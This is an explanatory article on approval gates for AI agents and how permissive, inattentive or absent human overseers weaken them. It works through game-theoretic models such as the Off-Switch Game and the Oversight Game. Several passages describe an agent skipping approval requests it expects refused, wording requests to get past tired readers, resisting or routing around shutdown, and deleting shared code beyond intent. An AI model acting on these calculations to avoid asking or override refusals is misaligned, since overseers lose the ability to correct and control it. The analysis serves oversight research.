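# When an AI agent asks for approval and the human overseer is permissive or inattentive

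## How approval requests keep an agent in check, and how the human can fail

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Some of these actions can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Many developers therefore let the agent take routine steps by itself and have a person approve the risky ones. This person, the overseer, may be an engineer whose job is to supervise the agent, or simply the user who gave it the task.

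Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers plans to run a command that deletes a folder of old log files. It can run the command immediately, or it can send the overseer a request and wait. The request is a line or two of text, with one button to approve and another to refuse. The command runs as proposed if the overseer approves, but after a refusal the agent has to find another way or stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked roughly like this by default for most users until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the program asked before it ran commands or changed files.

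Developers often write rules into the software around the model to decide which steps count as routine. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as an "approval gate", in which one set of rules blocks certain actions, another allows low-risk actions, and the rest go to a human. In other designs, the model itself judges whether to ask. Some harmful proposals reach a human and others do not in both kinds of design, so the calculation below applies to both. The agent's incentives differ, however, because a model can have a reason to avoid asking only if it chooses whether to ask.

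An agent that needed a person to watch every step would save that person little work, and agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. Asking for approval only on risky steps directs human attention to where it should matter most. It is hard to get the number of requests right, though. Users who receive too many begin to approve by reflex (approval fatigue), but if the agent asks too rarely, actions that cause irreversible damage go ahead without review.

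A monitor, human or automated, watches what the agent does and can stop an action whether or not the agent has asked about it. In a deferral-based scheme, the human can stop an action only if the agent first chooses to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a mathematical model of this arrangement, rules out human overrides whenever the agent acts without asking, because it is meant to describe settings in which forced intervention costs too much or is not feasible. Real products tend to mix the two approaches, since a user who is watching the screen can usually interrupt, although deferral is meant to make watching unnecessary.

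### Four ways to fail

An approval request protects people only if a human looks at it, recognises the danger and refuses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not mean having reliable oversight. Four failures are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

A permissive overseer reads the request and approves it unless something is plainly wrong. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of some code that were no longer used. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A permissive overseer who read that command would see that it matched the instruction and approve it. They would already be paying attention, so telling them to pay more would not help.

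People can also be permissive in advance, by writing a rule that lets a whole class of commands, including harmful ones, run without a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system). Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that had much the same effect in practice.

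An inattentive overseer approves requests without examining them. For example, an agent might make forty harmless requests to list files or restart a service, then ask to wipe a live database, which the overseer approves while reading e-mail. The lapse rate, ℓ, is the probability that the overseer approves a request without examining it.

An overseer may also read a request carefully and still miss the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 user reports about agents and their files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks like a routine installation step, but whoever approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Prompts that hid the real effect of a command played a part in 31 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had switched to a mode that approves everything, many of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.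 The counts come from people who had something to report, so they don't show how often each failure occurs among users at large. They do suggest that users who get prompts they cannot interpret stop reading them.

The danger may also come from a combination of requests. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer file and to send an e-mail, but doing one after the other can leak the file. An overseer who judges each request by itself will approve both.

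Finally, the overseer may be absent, for example when the agent asks at two in the morning. The designer decides beforehand whether the action goes ahead without an answer (fail-open) or not (fail-closed). Anthropic chose a fail-closed design for one such case. If its automated check has repeatedly blocked an agent and the program has no screen on which to ask a human, the program shuts down.

The first three failures look alike from the outside because the log entry is "approved" whether the overseer was lenient, was reading e-mail or did not understand the command.

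### False approvals and false refusals

All four failures can end in a false approval, in which a harmful action gets permission or, in a fail-open system, goes ahead because nobody answered. The opposite mistake is a false refusal, in which the overseer turns down a harmless action and the work stops needlessly. Any measure of oversight has to count both, since an overseer who refuses everything makes no false approvals but blocks every harmless action the agent asks about.

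Experiments differ in which approval errors they measure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who were asked to approve an agent's actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that appeared in their prompts, a false approval rate of 40.3%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) aims to measure both false approvals and refusals of legitimate requests. In that study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about unsafe and legitimate requests, using four different interfaces. Including legitimate requests matters because a warning that makes people refuse more of everything would look like a success if the experimenters counted only the unsafe requests.

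### How much harm gets through

Two numbers determine how much protection the scheme gives. The ask rate, *a*, is the share of harmful proposals about which the agent asks. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of harmful requests that the overseer refuses. A harmful proposal goes through if the agent acts alone, or if it asks and the overseer approves:

P(harmful proposal goes through) = (1 − *a*) + *a*·(1 − *d*) = 1 − *a*·*d*

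If an agent asks for approval of 95% of its harmful proposals (*a* = 0.95) and the overseer catches 13.6% of those it asks about (*d* = 0.136), the product *a*·*d* is about 0.13, so 87% of harmful proposals get through. Anthropic measured that catch rate when it showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each. If the agent asked every time, 86% would still get through. Raising the catch rate to 0.5 without changing how often the agent asks would lower the share to about 53%.

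Improving the catch rate helps more here because the share of harm prevented is the ask rate, *a*, times the catch rate, *d*. Near these values, raising the catch rate by one percentage point reduces harm by 0.95 points, while raising the ask rate by one point reduces it by 0.136, a seventh as much. Even if the agent always asked, a share of 1 − *d* of harmful proposals would still get through. When an agent rarely asks, the ask rate is the tighter limit. With *a* at 0.2, 80% of harmful proposals get through even if the overseer catches every one they review.

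A designer can't set *a* and *d* independently. An agent that asks more often about harmful actions will usually ask more often about harmless ones too, which gives the overseer more to read. In the example, if having the agent ask about every harmful action tires the overseer enough to lower the catch rate from 0.136 to below 0.129, more harm gets through than before.

The catch rate equals (1 − ℓ), the chance that the overseer examines a request, multiplied by the share of examined harmful requests that the overseer refuses. A catch rate of 0.136 could come from an overseer who skips 86% of requests and judges the rest perfectly, or from one who skips half and refuses about 27% of the harmful requests that remain. Anthropic's experiment recorded whether a tester approved the command, which does not distinguish between these cases. Shorter queues and fewer prompts, the remedy for skipping,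 would do little to correct poor judgment.

Suppose the server-maintenance agent makes 200 requests per working day, and one in 2,000 is harmful. The volume is realistic, since Anthropic writes that developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day from permission prompts. The rate of harm is an assumption, and a different rate would change the figures that follow. Over a year of 250 working days, the overseer receives 50,000 requests, about 25 of them harmful. That is one harmful request every ten working days, with about 2,000 harmless ones in between.

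An overseer with a catch rate of 0.136 refuses three or four of the 25 harmful requests a year and approves the rest. At a catch rate of 0.5, the overseer still approves twelve or thirteen. To average one false approval a year, the overseer would have to refuse 96% of harmful requests, and stay that attentive through long stretches in which every request is fine.

At this scale, an overseer who wrongly refuses just 1% of harmless requests will make about 500 such mistakes a year, or two every working day, compared with 25 harmful requests in total. Almost every refusal that the agent's users notice will then be a mistake, which gives them an obvious reason to want a more lenient overseer.

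A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since even a flawless overseer of the server agent would approve 99.95% of its requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably safe. To find out whether overseers are paying attention, an experimenter has to plant harmful requests and count how many they refuse, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

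### Active and passive loss of control

Researchers on AI risk place this sort of failure in a wider category, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large international group of experts, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It distinguishes two ways of losing that ability. In active loss of control, the system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it does or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing because they strongly trust the system and nobody requires them to check.

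An overseer who approves out of trust or habit belongs under the passive heading, because the agent did ask, the button works, and nobody has tampered with anything. The fit is imperfect because the report describes scenarios with no clear path to regaining control, and one bad command on one server is far from that, but the mechanism is the same. Passive and active cases can also be hard to tell apart. An agent that words its requests to get past a tired reader, or avoids asking because it expects a refusal, is actively undermining control, even though it relies on human weakness to do so.

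Researchers have studied passive loss of control less than the active kind, as the 2025 report acknowledges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions the distinction in a footnote, and its section on loss of control focuses on the active kind.

### Three sorts of guarantee

Theorists and developers may promise different things when they call an approval scheme safe, and an unreliable overseer weakens some of those promises more than others.

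Some guarantees concern the agent's incentives. They give conditions under which the agent does best by asking when it should, or cannot gain by acting alone at the human's expense. Overman and Bayati prove a guarantee of the second kind for their model. These guarantees can still hold when the overseer approves everything, but they are then worth very little because asking and acting alone lead to the same result.

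Other guarantees concern outcomes, for instance that no unsafe action is ever carried out, and the formula applies to them directly. The probability 1 − *a*·*d* is zero only if the agent asks about every harmful proposal and the overseer refuses every one, so any lapse breaks the guarantee. A weaker guarantee, such as fewer than one harmful action a year, may still hold despite some lapses, and one can calculate how many.

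Another possible guarantee is that the agent and its safeguards together do no worse than the human would have done deciding alone. Anthropic argues this way for the automated check that replaced most of its permission prompts, which it says matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tried. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. But this standard is low when the human performs poorly. A safeguard that stopped only one dangerous command in five would also have met it, because it would still have done better than the testers.

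## When an agent gains by asking a fallible human

If the agent decides whether to ask, how often it asks depends partly on what it stands to gain by asking. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) calculated that gain for a machine that can disable its own off switch. Their mathematics also covers approval requests, because an agent that acts without asking takes the decision away from the human, just as one that disables its switch does.

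In the game, the agent has one action in mind, which is worth U to the human. U is positive if the action would leave the human better off and negative if it would do harm. The human knows U, an assumption that Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop. The agent has only a belief about U, in the form of a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

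- act alone, which yields U;
- abstain, which yields 0 (in the original game, the agent switches itself off);
- ask, which yields U if the human approves and 0 if the human refuses.

The agent's only aim is to do as well as possible for the human, so it avoids asking only when it expects to serve the human better that way. This assumption is generous, but it separates the effects of an unreliable human from those of a hostile agent. Overman and Bayati show that their Oversight Game reduces to this game when the human examines every request and can only approve the action or switch the agent off.

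### Why asking a perfect human never loses

Suppose the human approves every action that is worth zero or more and refuses every action that is worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such a human rational. Let U⁺ be the benefit of the action, or zero if it is harmful, and let U⁻ be the size of the harm, or zero if the action is beneficial. An action worth −20 therefore has U⁺ = 0 and U⁻ = 20. With E[ ] for the average over the agent's belief, the options are worth:

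- acting alone: E[U⁺] − E[U⁻]
- abstaining: 0
- asking: E[U⁺]

The human approves every good action and refuses every bad one, so asking keeps the whole benefit and avoids the whole harm. It beats acting alone by E[U⁻] and abstaining by E[U⁺]. Neither quantity can be negative, so asking is never worse than either alternative, which is the paper's first theorem. The agent's incentive to ask, Δ, is the advantage of asking over the better of the two alternatives. Δ is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is 99.9% sure that the action is good.

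The agent's incentive to ask depends heavily on how unsure it is about U. Suppose its belief about U is a bell curve centred on 1. Asking a perfect human then gains about 0.40 over acting alone if the standard deviation is 2, 0.083 if it is 1, and only 0.004 if it is 0.5.

An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by asking even a perfect human, because it already knows the answer. If it thinks the human might answer wrongly, asking is strictly worse than doing what it believes is right. Clark (2026) builds on this case in *The Veto Variable*. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human intervention, a veto is only a risk to that goal.

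The theorem also requires the human's answer to depend on U. If the human approves with a fixed probability whatever the action is, the expected value of asking is that probability times E[U], which can't exceed the better of acting and abstaining. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about humans who decide at random, but an overseer who approves everything is the same case with probability one, so asking has the same expected value as acting without asking.

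### Noisy humans and uncertain agents

The original paper then allows for mistakes. A "noisily rational" human approves an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is perfect, and as β grows the answer approaches a coin toss. If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to ask is

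Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, so its average measures how well the human's answers track the action's value. C is the event that the human overrides what the agent would have done by itself, either by refusing an action it would have carried out or by approving one it would have dropped. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if those overrides happened at random, regardless of how good the action was. The agent should ask only if the information in the answers, scaled by its own uncertainty, is greater than that loss.

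An overseer who approves everything makes π′(U) zero everywhere. If the agent expects the action to do good on balance, this overseer never overrides it, so Δ is zero. If the agent expects harm, the approval overrides its decision to abstain, so Δ is −|μ| and the agent does better not to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the passenger were an adult, or the car were less sure of its instructions, offering one could be the better choice.

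Making the agent less sure of itself than its evidence warrants can strengthen its incentive to ask, but the paper's simulations show that it also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that knows too little about what the human wants can't pick a good action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The agent may also be able to learn about U without a human. The paper warns that it might disable the switch, gather the information and only then decide.

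Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that an agent must be uncertain about the human's preferences before it has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their more realistic setting, the agent learns those preferences from a list of pairwise choices (the running example is how much butter someone prefers in a risotto), and the human chooses more or less at random between options of similar value.

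In both models, people err mostly when little is at stake. At β = 1, a noisily rational human approves an action worth +1 73% of the time but approves one worth −20 about twice in a billion requests. An overseer who is reading e-mail approves the deletion of a live database as readily as the listing of a folder, so a model of inattention has to allow for errors that don't become rarer as the stakes rise.

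Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, provide such a model. They drop the bell curve and the formula for noise, and let the human be wrong with any probability, which may differ between good and bad actions. The agent's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of good actions, the average value of bad ones, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Asking is worth

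The expected value of asking the human is P(good) × P(human approves a good action) × (average value of good actions) + P(bad) × P(human approves a bad action) × (average value of bad actions).

This is the formula in the proof. The theorem as printed has a slip in the last term, which uses the chance that the human is right about a bad action instead of the chance that the human is wrong.

To get this result, Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has exactly the opposite preferences. Benavoli and colleagues object that a person who tries to minimise their own welfare is an artificial construction. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, which uses only the probabilities of approval. A more practical limit is that the five numbers suffice only if the human's chance of error is unrelated to the size of the benefit or harm. For example, overseers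 who miss small dangers but catch large ones do better than the formula implies.

### What lapses and false refusals each do

Neither the original paper nor Wängberg's separates the overseer who approves without looking from the one who refuses too much. The following derivation, which appears in neither, takes a few lines from the formula above. Let *d* be the catch rate, *f* the share of harmless requests that the overseer wrongly refuses, and *c* the cost of asking, such as the delay and the overseer's time, in the same units as U. Asking is then worth

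(1 − *f*)·E[U⁺] − (1 − *d*)·E[U⁻] − *c*,

and it beats acting alone if

*d*·E[U⁻] > *f*·E[U⁺] + *c*.

The left-hand side is the harm that the overseer's correct refusals prevent. It has to exceed the benefit lost to wrong refusals plus the burden of asking.

If an overseer's only failing is a lapse rate of ℓ, then *f* is zero and *d* is 1 − ℓ. Asking is worth E[U⁺] − ℓ·E[U⁻] − *c*, which is (1 − ℓ)·E[U⁻] − *c* more than acting alone. As ℓ rises towards one, this difference falls towards −*c*. A high enough lapse rate therefore makes asking worse than acting alone if *c* is even slightly above zero, but not if *c* is zero.

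Suppose a mostly safe action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01. Then E[U⁺] is 0.99 and E[U⁻] is 0.20. Acting alone yields 0.79 on average and asking a perfect human yields 0.99, so asking gains 0.20. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers would imply a lapse rate of 0.864 if every miss were a lapse. At that rate, asking yields 0.817 and the gain falls to 0.027. An agent that subtracts 3% of the value of a good action for interrupting someone would now act alone, because by its own calculation that yields more.

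Even if asking carries no penalty, false refusals can make it worse than acting. With an overseer who never lapses and catches every harmful action, asking is still worse once they refuse more than about 20% of good actions (0.20/0.99). The noisily rational human with β = 1 would stop practically every disaster but refuse 27% of actions worth +1, so the agent does better for them by not asking.

An overseer with a lapse rate of ℓ = 0.864 examines only 13.6% of requests. Refusing about 2.7% of all good requests is then enough to cancel the gain from asking. This is about 20% of the good requests they examine, the same break-even rate as without lapses. The rate doesn't change because lapses reduce the benefit of oversight and the harm from refusing good requests by the same proportion.

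The same inequality applies to the server-maintenance agent, with one harmful request in 2,000 and an overseer who wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones. Suppose asking takes no time or effort. If the overseer catches every harmful request, asking is worthwhile once a harmful action is about 20 times as bad as a harmless one is good. At a catch rate of 0.136, the ratio has to be about 147. Losing a live database is easily that bad, but misplacing a log file may not be. An agent that estimates these numbers correctly would keep asking about the database and stop asking about the log file, which is roughly what a designer would want, but it is difficult for the agent to tell the two kinds of case apart.

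Now consider a risky action worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. E[U⁺] is 0.9 and E[U⁻] is 2, so acting alone loses 1.1 on average, and a well-meaning agent without an overseer would abstain. Asking a perfect overseer yields 0.9, so the action becomes worth proposing. With lapses, asking yields 0.9 − 2ℓ, which is negative when ℓ exceeds 0.45, so the agent then does better to abstain than to ask.

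| Average value of each option, if asking is free | Mostly safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0.79 | −1.10 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect overseer | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Ask an overseer with ℓ = 0.864 | 0.82 | −0.83 |
| Ask an overseer who approves everything | 0.79 | −1.10 |

With the risky action, adding an overseer can make the outcome worse. An agent that wrongly assumes the overseer is careful will ask for approval, because it expects to gain 0.9. If the true lapse rate is 0.864, the overseer will approve most of the harmful actions the agent proposes, and the agent will lose 0.83 on average. Without an overseer, it would have abstained and lost nothing.

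Approval from this overseer is also weak evidence that the action is safe. At ℓ = 0.864, approval lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 8.8%, and the action still has a negative expected value. An agent that understood this wouldn't act even with permission, but in the original game, an agent that asks and receives approval always acts.

### When obedience costs value

In the risky case, an agent would serve the human better if it didn't always do as it was told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which the human gives an order at every step and the agent decides whether to follow it. The paper compares a blindly obedient agent with one that treats each order as evidence of what the human wants and then does what seems best. If its model of the human is right, the agent that infers preferences never does worse on average. The two agents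 behave the same only when the human is perfectly rational. When the human makes mistakes, blind obedience therefore loses some value, and in the long run it loses more the worse the orders are.

The result depends on the agent having the right model. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, an agent whose model left out things the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than blind obedience. An agent whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient and still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the agent obeys every order (ten orders in their experiment) and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If not, it keeps obeying. They conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

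An agent that asks for approval can disobey by declining to carry out an action the overseer has approved, or by carrying out one the overseer has refused. These carry very different risks. Declining forfeits at most the benefit of the action, and in the risky case it turns a loss of 0.83 into zero. Overriding a refusal removes the only protection the scheme offers. Milli and colleagues' theorem doesn't distinguish between the two, because their agent picks whatever has the highest expected value. A designer could allow the first and forbid the second, which would keep much of the benefit of a cautious agent without weakening the overseer's veto.

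### An agent with the wrong model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenges the assumption that the agent's model is correct. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the Off-Switch Game, an agent learns what people value from what they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a wrong model to future work. In Carey's main example, the agent has a mistaken model of the human's values, but he argues that other mistakes, such as a wrong prior belief, would cause similar problems.

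In his game, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human. The human knows which value the gamble has and can recommend an action. With probability 0.1, a programming error has flipped a sign in the agent's reward function, so that it values the bad gamble at 54 instead of −50. An agent with this error takes the gamble whatever the human recommends. The error and the bad gamble coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value for them whatever they do.

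Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent believes the human is mistaken and so has no reason to obey. Carey then adds a hard-coded rule that forces the agent to shut down on command. Now the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent does something else, which yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the point where the human can order a shutdown, the expected value is negative again.

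Carey also tries rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward leads even a correctly programmed agent to shut down, which makes it useless. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit. He also doesn't think Milli's trial period would catch every error. An agent that can't tell the good version of an action from the bad one may see the human repeatedly choose "the action", conclude that it predicts people perfectly, and then always perform the bad version.

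Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the agent is badly wrong. An approval gate in the software around the model serves a similar purpose, provided that the agent can't reach the same result by another route. In Carey's example, though, the human always recognises the bad action and orders the shutdown, and the module still depends on someone giving that order.

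### Deference as a fixed priority

A designer can also build the willingness to ask into the agent's goals, so that it doesn't depend on a calculation about how good the human is. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Asking scores +1 on the first objective, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. The weight on this objective is so large that no possible gain on the others could make up for the difference.

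It follows that the agent always asks. Nayebi proves this for a single decision and notes that it holds for any pattern of human error of the kind Wängberg and colleagues consider. False refusals gave the agent in the Off-Switch Game a reason to act alone, but here they do not affect whether it asks. The proofs also cover an agent that has learned its objectives only approximately. The probability that it acts without permission, lies or takes an irreversible step then has an upper bound proportional to the learning error.

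Always asking leaves the human worse off in the risky case. In Nayebi's one-step game, an agent that abstains gets the same penalty as one that acts alone, so it submits the action even if it expects the overseer to approve without reading. At ℓ = 0.864, the human loses 0.83 on average, a loss that an agent that only wanted to do good would have avoided. Nayebi's multi-step version lets the agent choose which action to submit, so it could propose something harmless instead. That would again rely on the agent's judgement to make up for the human's.

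Nayebi shows that deference doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In his example, the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the overseer always approves. The agent asks, tells the truth, waits for permission and then takes the harmful action. A careful overseer would have switched the agent off, for a result of −1, so the approval accounts for only half the loss. If switching off were worth zero, as in the Off-Switch Game, the approval would account for all of it.

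To prove that people benefit on balance, Nayebi has to add an assumption about the human, which he calls Vigilance. The human must always order a stop when the information available to them implies that the action is worse than stopping. He also assumes that switching off does no harm on average. Under both assumptions, the expected outcome is at least zero. An overseer who approves 86% of harmful requests without reading them falls far short of Vigilance, and no change to the agent's priorities would change that.

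Nayebi's design sets the ask rate to one, so how much harm gets through depends only on the catch rate. The agent also asks about every routine step, because its highest priority rewards waiting however small the risk. The server-maintenance agent would go from making 200 requests a day to making one for every command it runs, which invites approval fatigue.

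## What the Oversight Game guarantees when the human trusts by default

Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game penalizes every request and every review, because asking about everything, as Nayebi's agent does, is burdensome. They look for conditions under which an agent and a human can reduce these penalties without letting harm through. They prove that, under such conditions, an agent can't gain by dropping a request if that leaves the human worse off, and that there is a safe arrangement that uses as little oversight as possible. If the human trusts by default, the first result remains true but no longer prevents any harm, and the second doesn't apply.

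### How the game works

In the game, a trained agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder of logs, at every step of a task. The designer leaves this agent unchanged and adds a layer in which two players decide what happens to each proposal. The AI player can *play* (act alone) or *ask*. The human can *trust* (let the proposal through unexamined) or *oversee*.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
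|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposal goes ahead | Human decides |

The agent's proposed action can be changed only when the agent asks and the human oversees. The human may then let the proposal stand, replace it with another action or shut the agent down.

The agent and the human choose at the same time, so the human's choice can depend on the agent's situation but not on whether the agent has just asked. Overman and Bayati justify this by pointing out that people can't always watch every decision in real time, so each step involves an implicit choice about whether to look.

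Here, the lapse rate ℓ is the probability that the human trusts when the agent asks. The calculations below assume that a human who oversees always stops a harmful action, as happens in the paper's experiments, so the catch rate is 1 − ℓ.

For their strongest results, Overman and Bayati give both players the same reward, which consists of three costs:

R = −λ·[an unsafe action goes ahead] − c_ask·[the agent asks] − c_over·[the human oversees]

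Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ is large and the other two penalties are small. In the paper's first experiment, λ is 50 and the others are 0.1 each. A designer using this reward has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, but doesn't need to know what goal the agent originally learned to pursue. The penalty for overseeing applies whenever the human oversees, even if the agent acts alone and overseeing has no effect.

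### What Overman and Bayati prove

Their first theorem applies if the game is a Markov potential game. "Markov" means that the game moves through a series of states, and the next state depends only on the current one and on what the players do. In a potential game, a single function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy and the other doesn't, the change in that player's total reward equals the change in Φ. The definition comes from Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. It allows each player's total reward, or value, to be split in two:

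- V(agent) = Φ + U(agent), where U(agent) depends only on the human's strategy;
- V(human) = Φ + U(human), where U(human) depends only on the agent's strategy.

Neither player can affect their own U. If both players share one reward, Φ is the total of that reward and both U terms are zero. Otherwise, the condition is hard to meet. Leonardos and colleagues show that even a simple game in which every player wants to coordinate can fail to meet it exactly, because the players' choices affect both the rewards and the next state.

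The theorem also assumes that U(human) doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. This excludes overseers who benefit from the requests themselves, such as a trainee who learns from each one.

If both conditions hold and the agent does at least as well by switching from asking to playing in one state, Theorem 1 guarantees that the human does no worse. The agent's strategy doesn't affect U(agent), so a switch that doesn't lower the agent's value doesn't lower Φ. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U(human), and neither is negative. Theorem 4 applies the same argument to a series of switches, so if the agent switches one state at a time and never does worse by it, the human does no worse at any step.

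When the human and the agent share a reward, the result is immediate because their values are equal. Overman and Bayati also describe a variant with different rewards, in which overseeing always shuts the agent down. In this variant, they assume that the human values the outcome of each proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. This assumption implies that any action that benefits the agent also benefits the human, which is already close to the theorem's conclusion.

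A pair of strategies is safe if the probability of ever carrying out an unsafe action is exactly zero. Overman and Bayati prove in Theorem 2 that if the players share the reward and at least one safe pair exists, the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium among safe pairs. This means neither player can reduce that cost by changing strategy alone without making an unsafe action possible. The proof uses the fact that the penalty λ never applies to a safe pair, so the reward consists only of the costs of asking and overseeing. If a player could lower those costs while keeping the pair safe, the original pair would not have had the lowest cost.

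Theorem 3 limits how much task performance this safe arrangement gives up. If each correction loses at most ε compared with following the original agent, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which future rewards are discounted at each step. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 100ε. The limit applies to shutdowns only if shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

### When the human always trusts

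Now suppose the human trusts in every state. Asking then has the same result as acting alone, except that it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, so the agent does better by not asking.

Suppose a task has three dangerous states, and the agent proposes an unsafe action in each. If it asks for approval all three times, its total reward is −150.3 (ignoring discounting), because it loses 50 for each unsafe action and 0.1 for each request. If it drops the requests one at a time, the total rises to −150.2, then −150.1, then −150. The human shares this reward, so their value rises too. Theorems 1 and 4 hold at every step, yet all three unsafe actions still go ahead.

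The theorems hold the human's behaviour fixed and compare only the agent's two options, asking for approval and acting alone. They leave out what a careful human would have achieved. The guarantee is correct, because a person who never reads the requests is slightly better off without them, but it isn't evidence that the agent is safe.

The shutdown variant has the same result. If the human always trusts, then however harmful the action is, the agent is indifferent between asking and playing, and the human avoids the burden of a request if the agent plays.

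Theorem 2 is more fragile because a pair of strategies is safe only if the human is certain to oversee in every dangerous state the agent reaches. If the agent reaches three such states and the human has an independent 10% chance of lapsing in each, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. At a lapse rate of 1%, it is still about 3%. The human could steer the agent away from these states earlier, as sometimes happens in the paper's grid experiment, but that correction would also have to be certain.

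If people have an unavoidable chance of lapsing in every state, and the agent would eventually do something unsafe if left to itself, then no pair of strategies is safe, because the human could lapse every time it matters. Theorem 2 assumes that a safe pair exists, so it doesn't apply in this case.

Unlike in the Off-Switch Game, the agent in the Oversight Game can't make up for a careless human by abstaining. It has to play or ask, and a human who trusts lets the proposal through either way. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes the Oversight Game as one of full information, so the agent can recognise an unsafe proposal and still have no way to stop it.

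A designer could add the option to abstain, but would then need a different reward, because none of the three penalties depends on whether the agent finishes its task. An agent that could abstain without a penalty would do best by always abstaining.

### An equilibrium without oversight

If the human always trusts, the agent does best by always playing. If the agent always plays, overseeing has no effect and costs 0.1 a step, so the human does best by always trusting. "Always play, always trust" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone. Overman and Bayati don't derive this equilibrium, but it follows directly from their shared reward. In a single dangerous state, with their penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1, both players receive:

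| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

A player who moves from the top-left corner while the other stays ends up with −50.1. Both have to move together to reach −0.2. A larger penalty doesn't help, because even with λ at a million, a player who moved alone would lose an extra 0.1. Adding more states doesn't help either, because requests have no effect while the human always trusts, and reviews have no effect while the agent always plays.

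This is consistent with Theorem 2, which shows that a safe equilibrium can exist but does not rule out others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves the general point with a simple game in which two players share a reward. They receive 0 if both choose the first action, receive K if both choose the second, and lose P if their choices differ. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium for any P above zero, however large K is. The table above is this game with K = 49.8, P = 0.1, and 50 subtracted from every entry.

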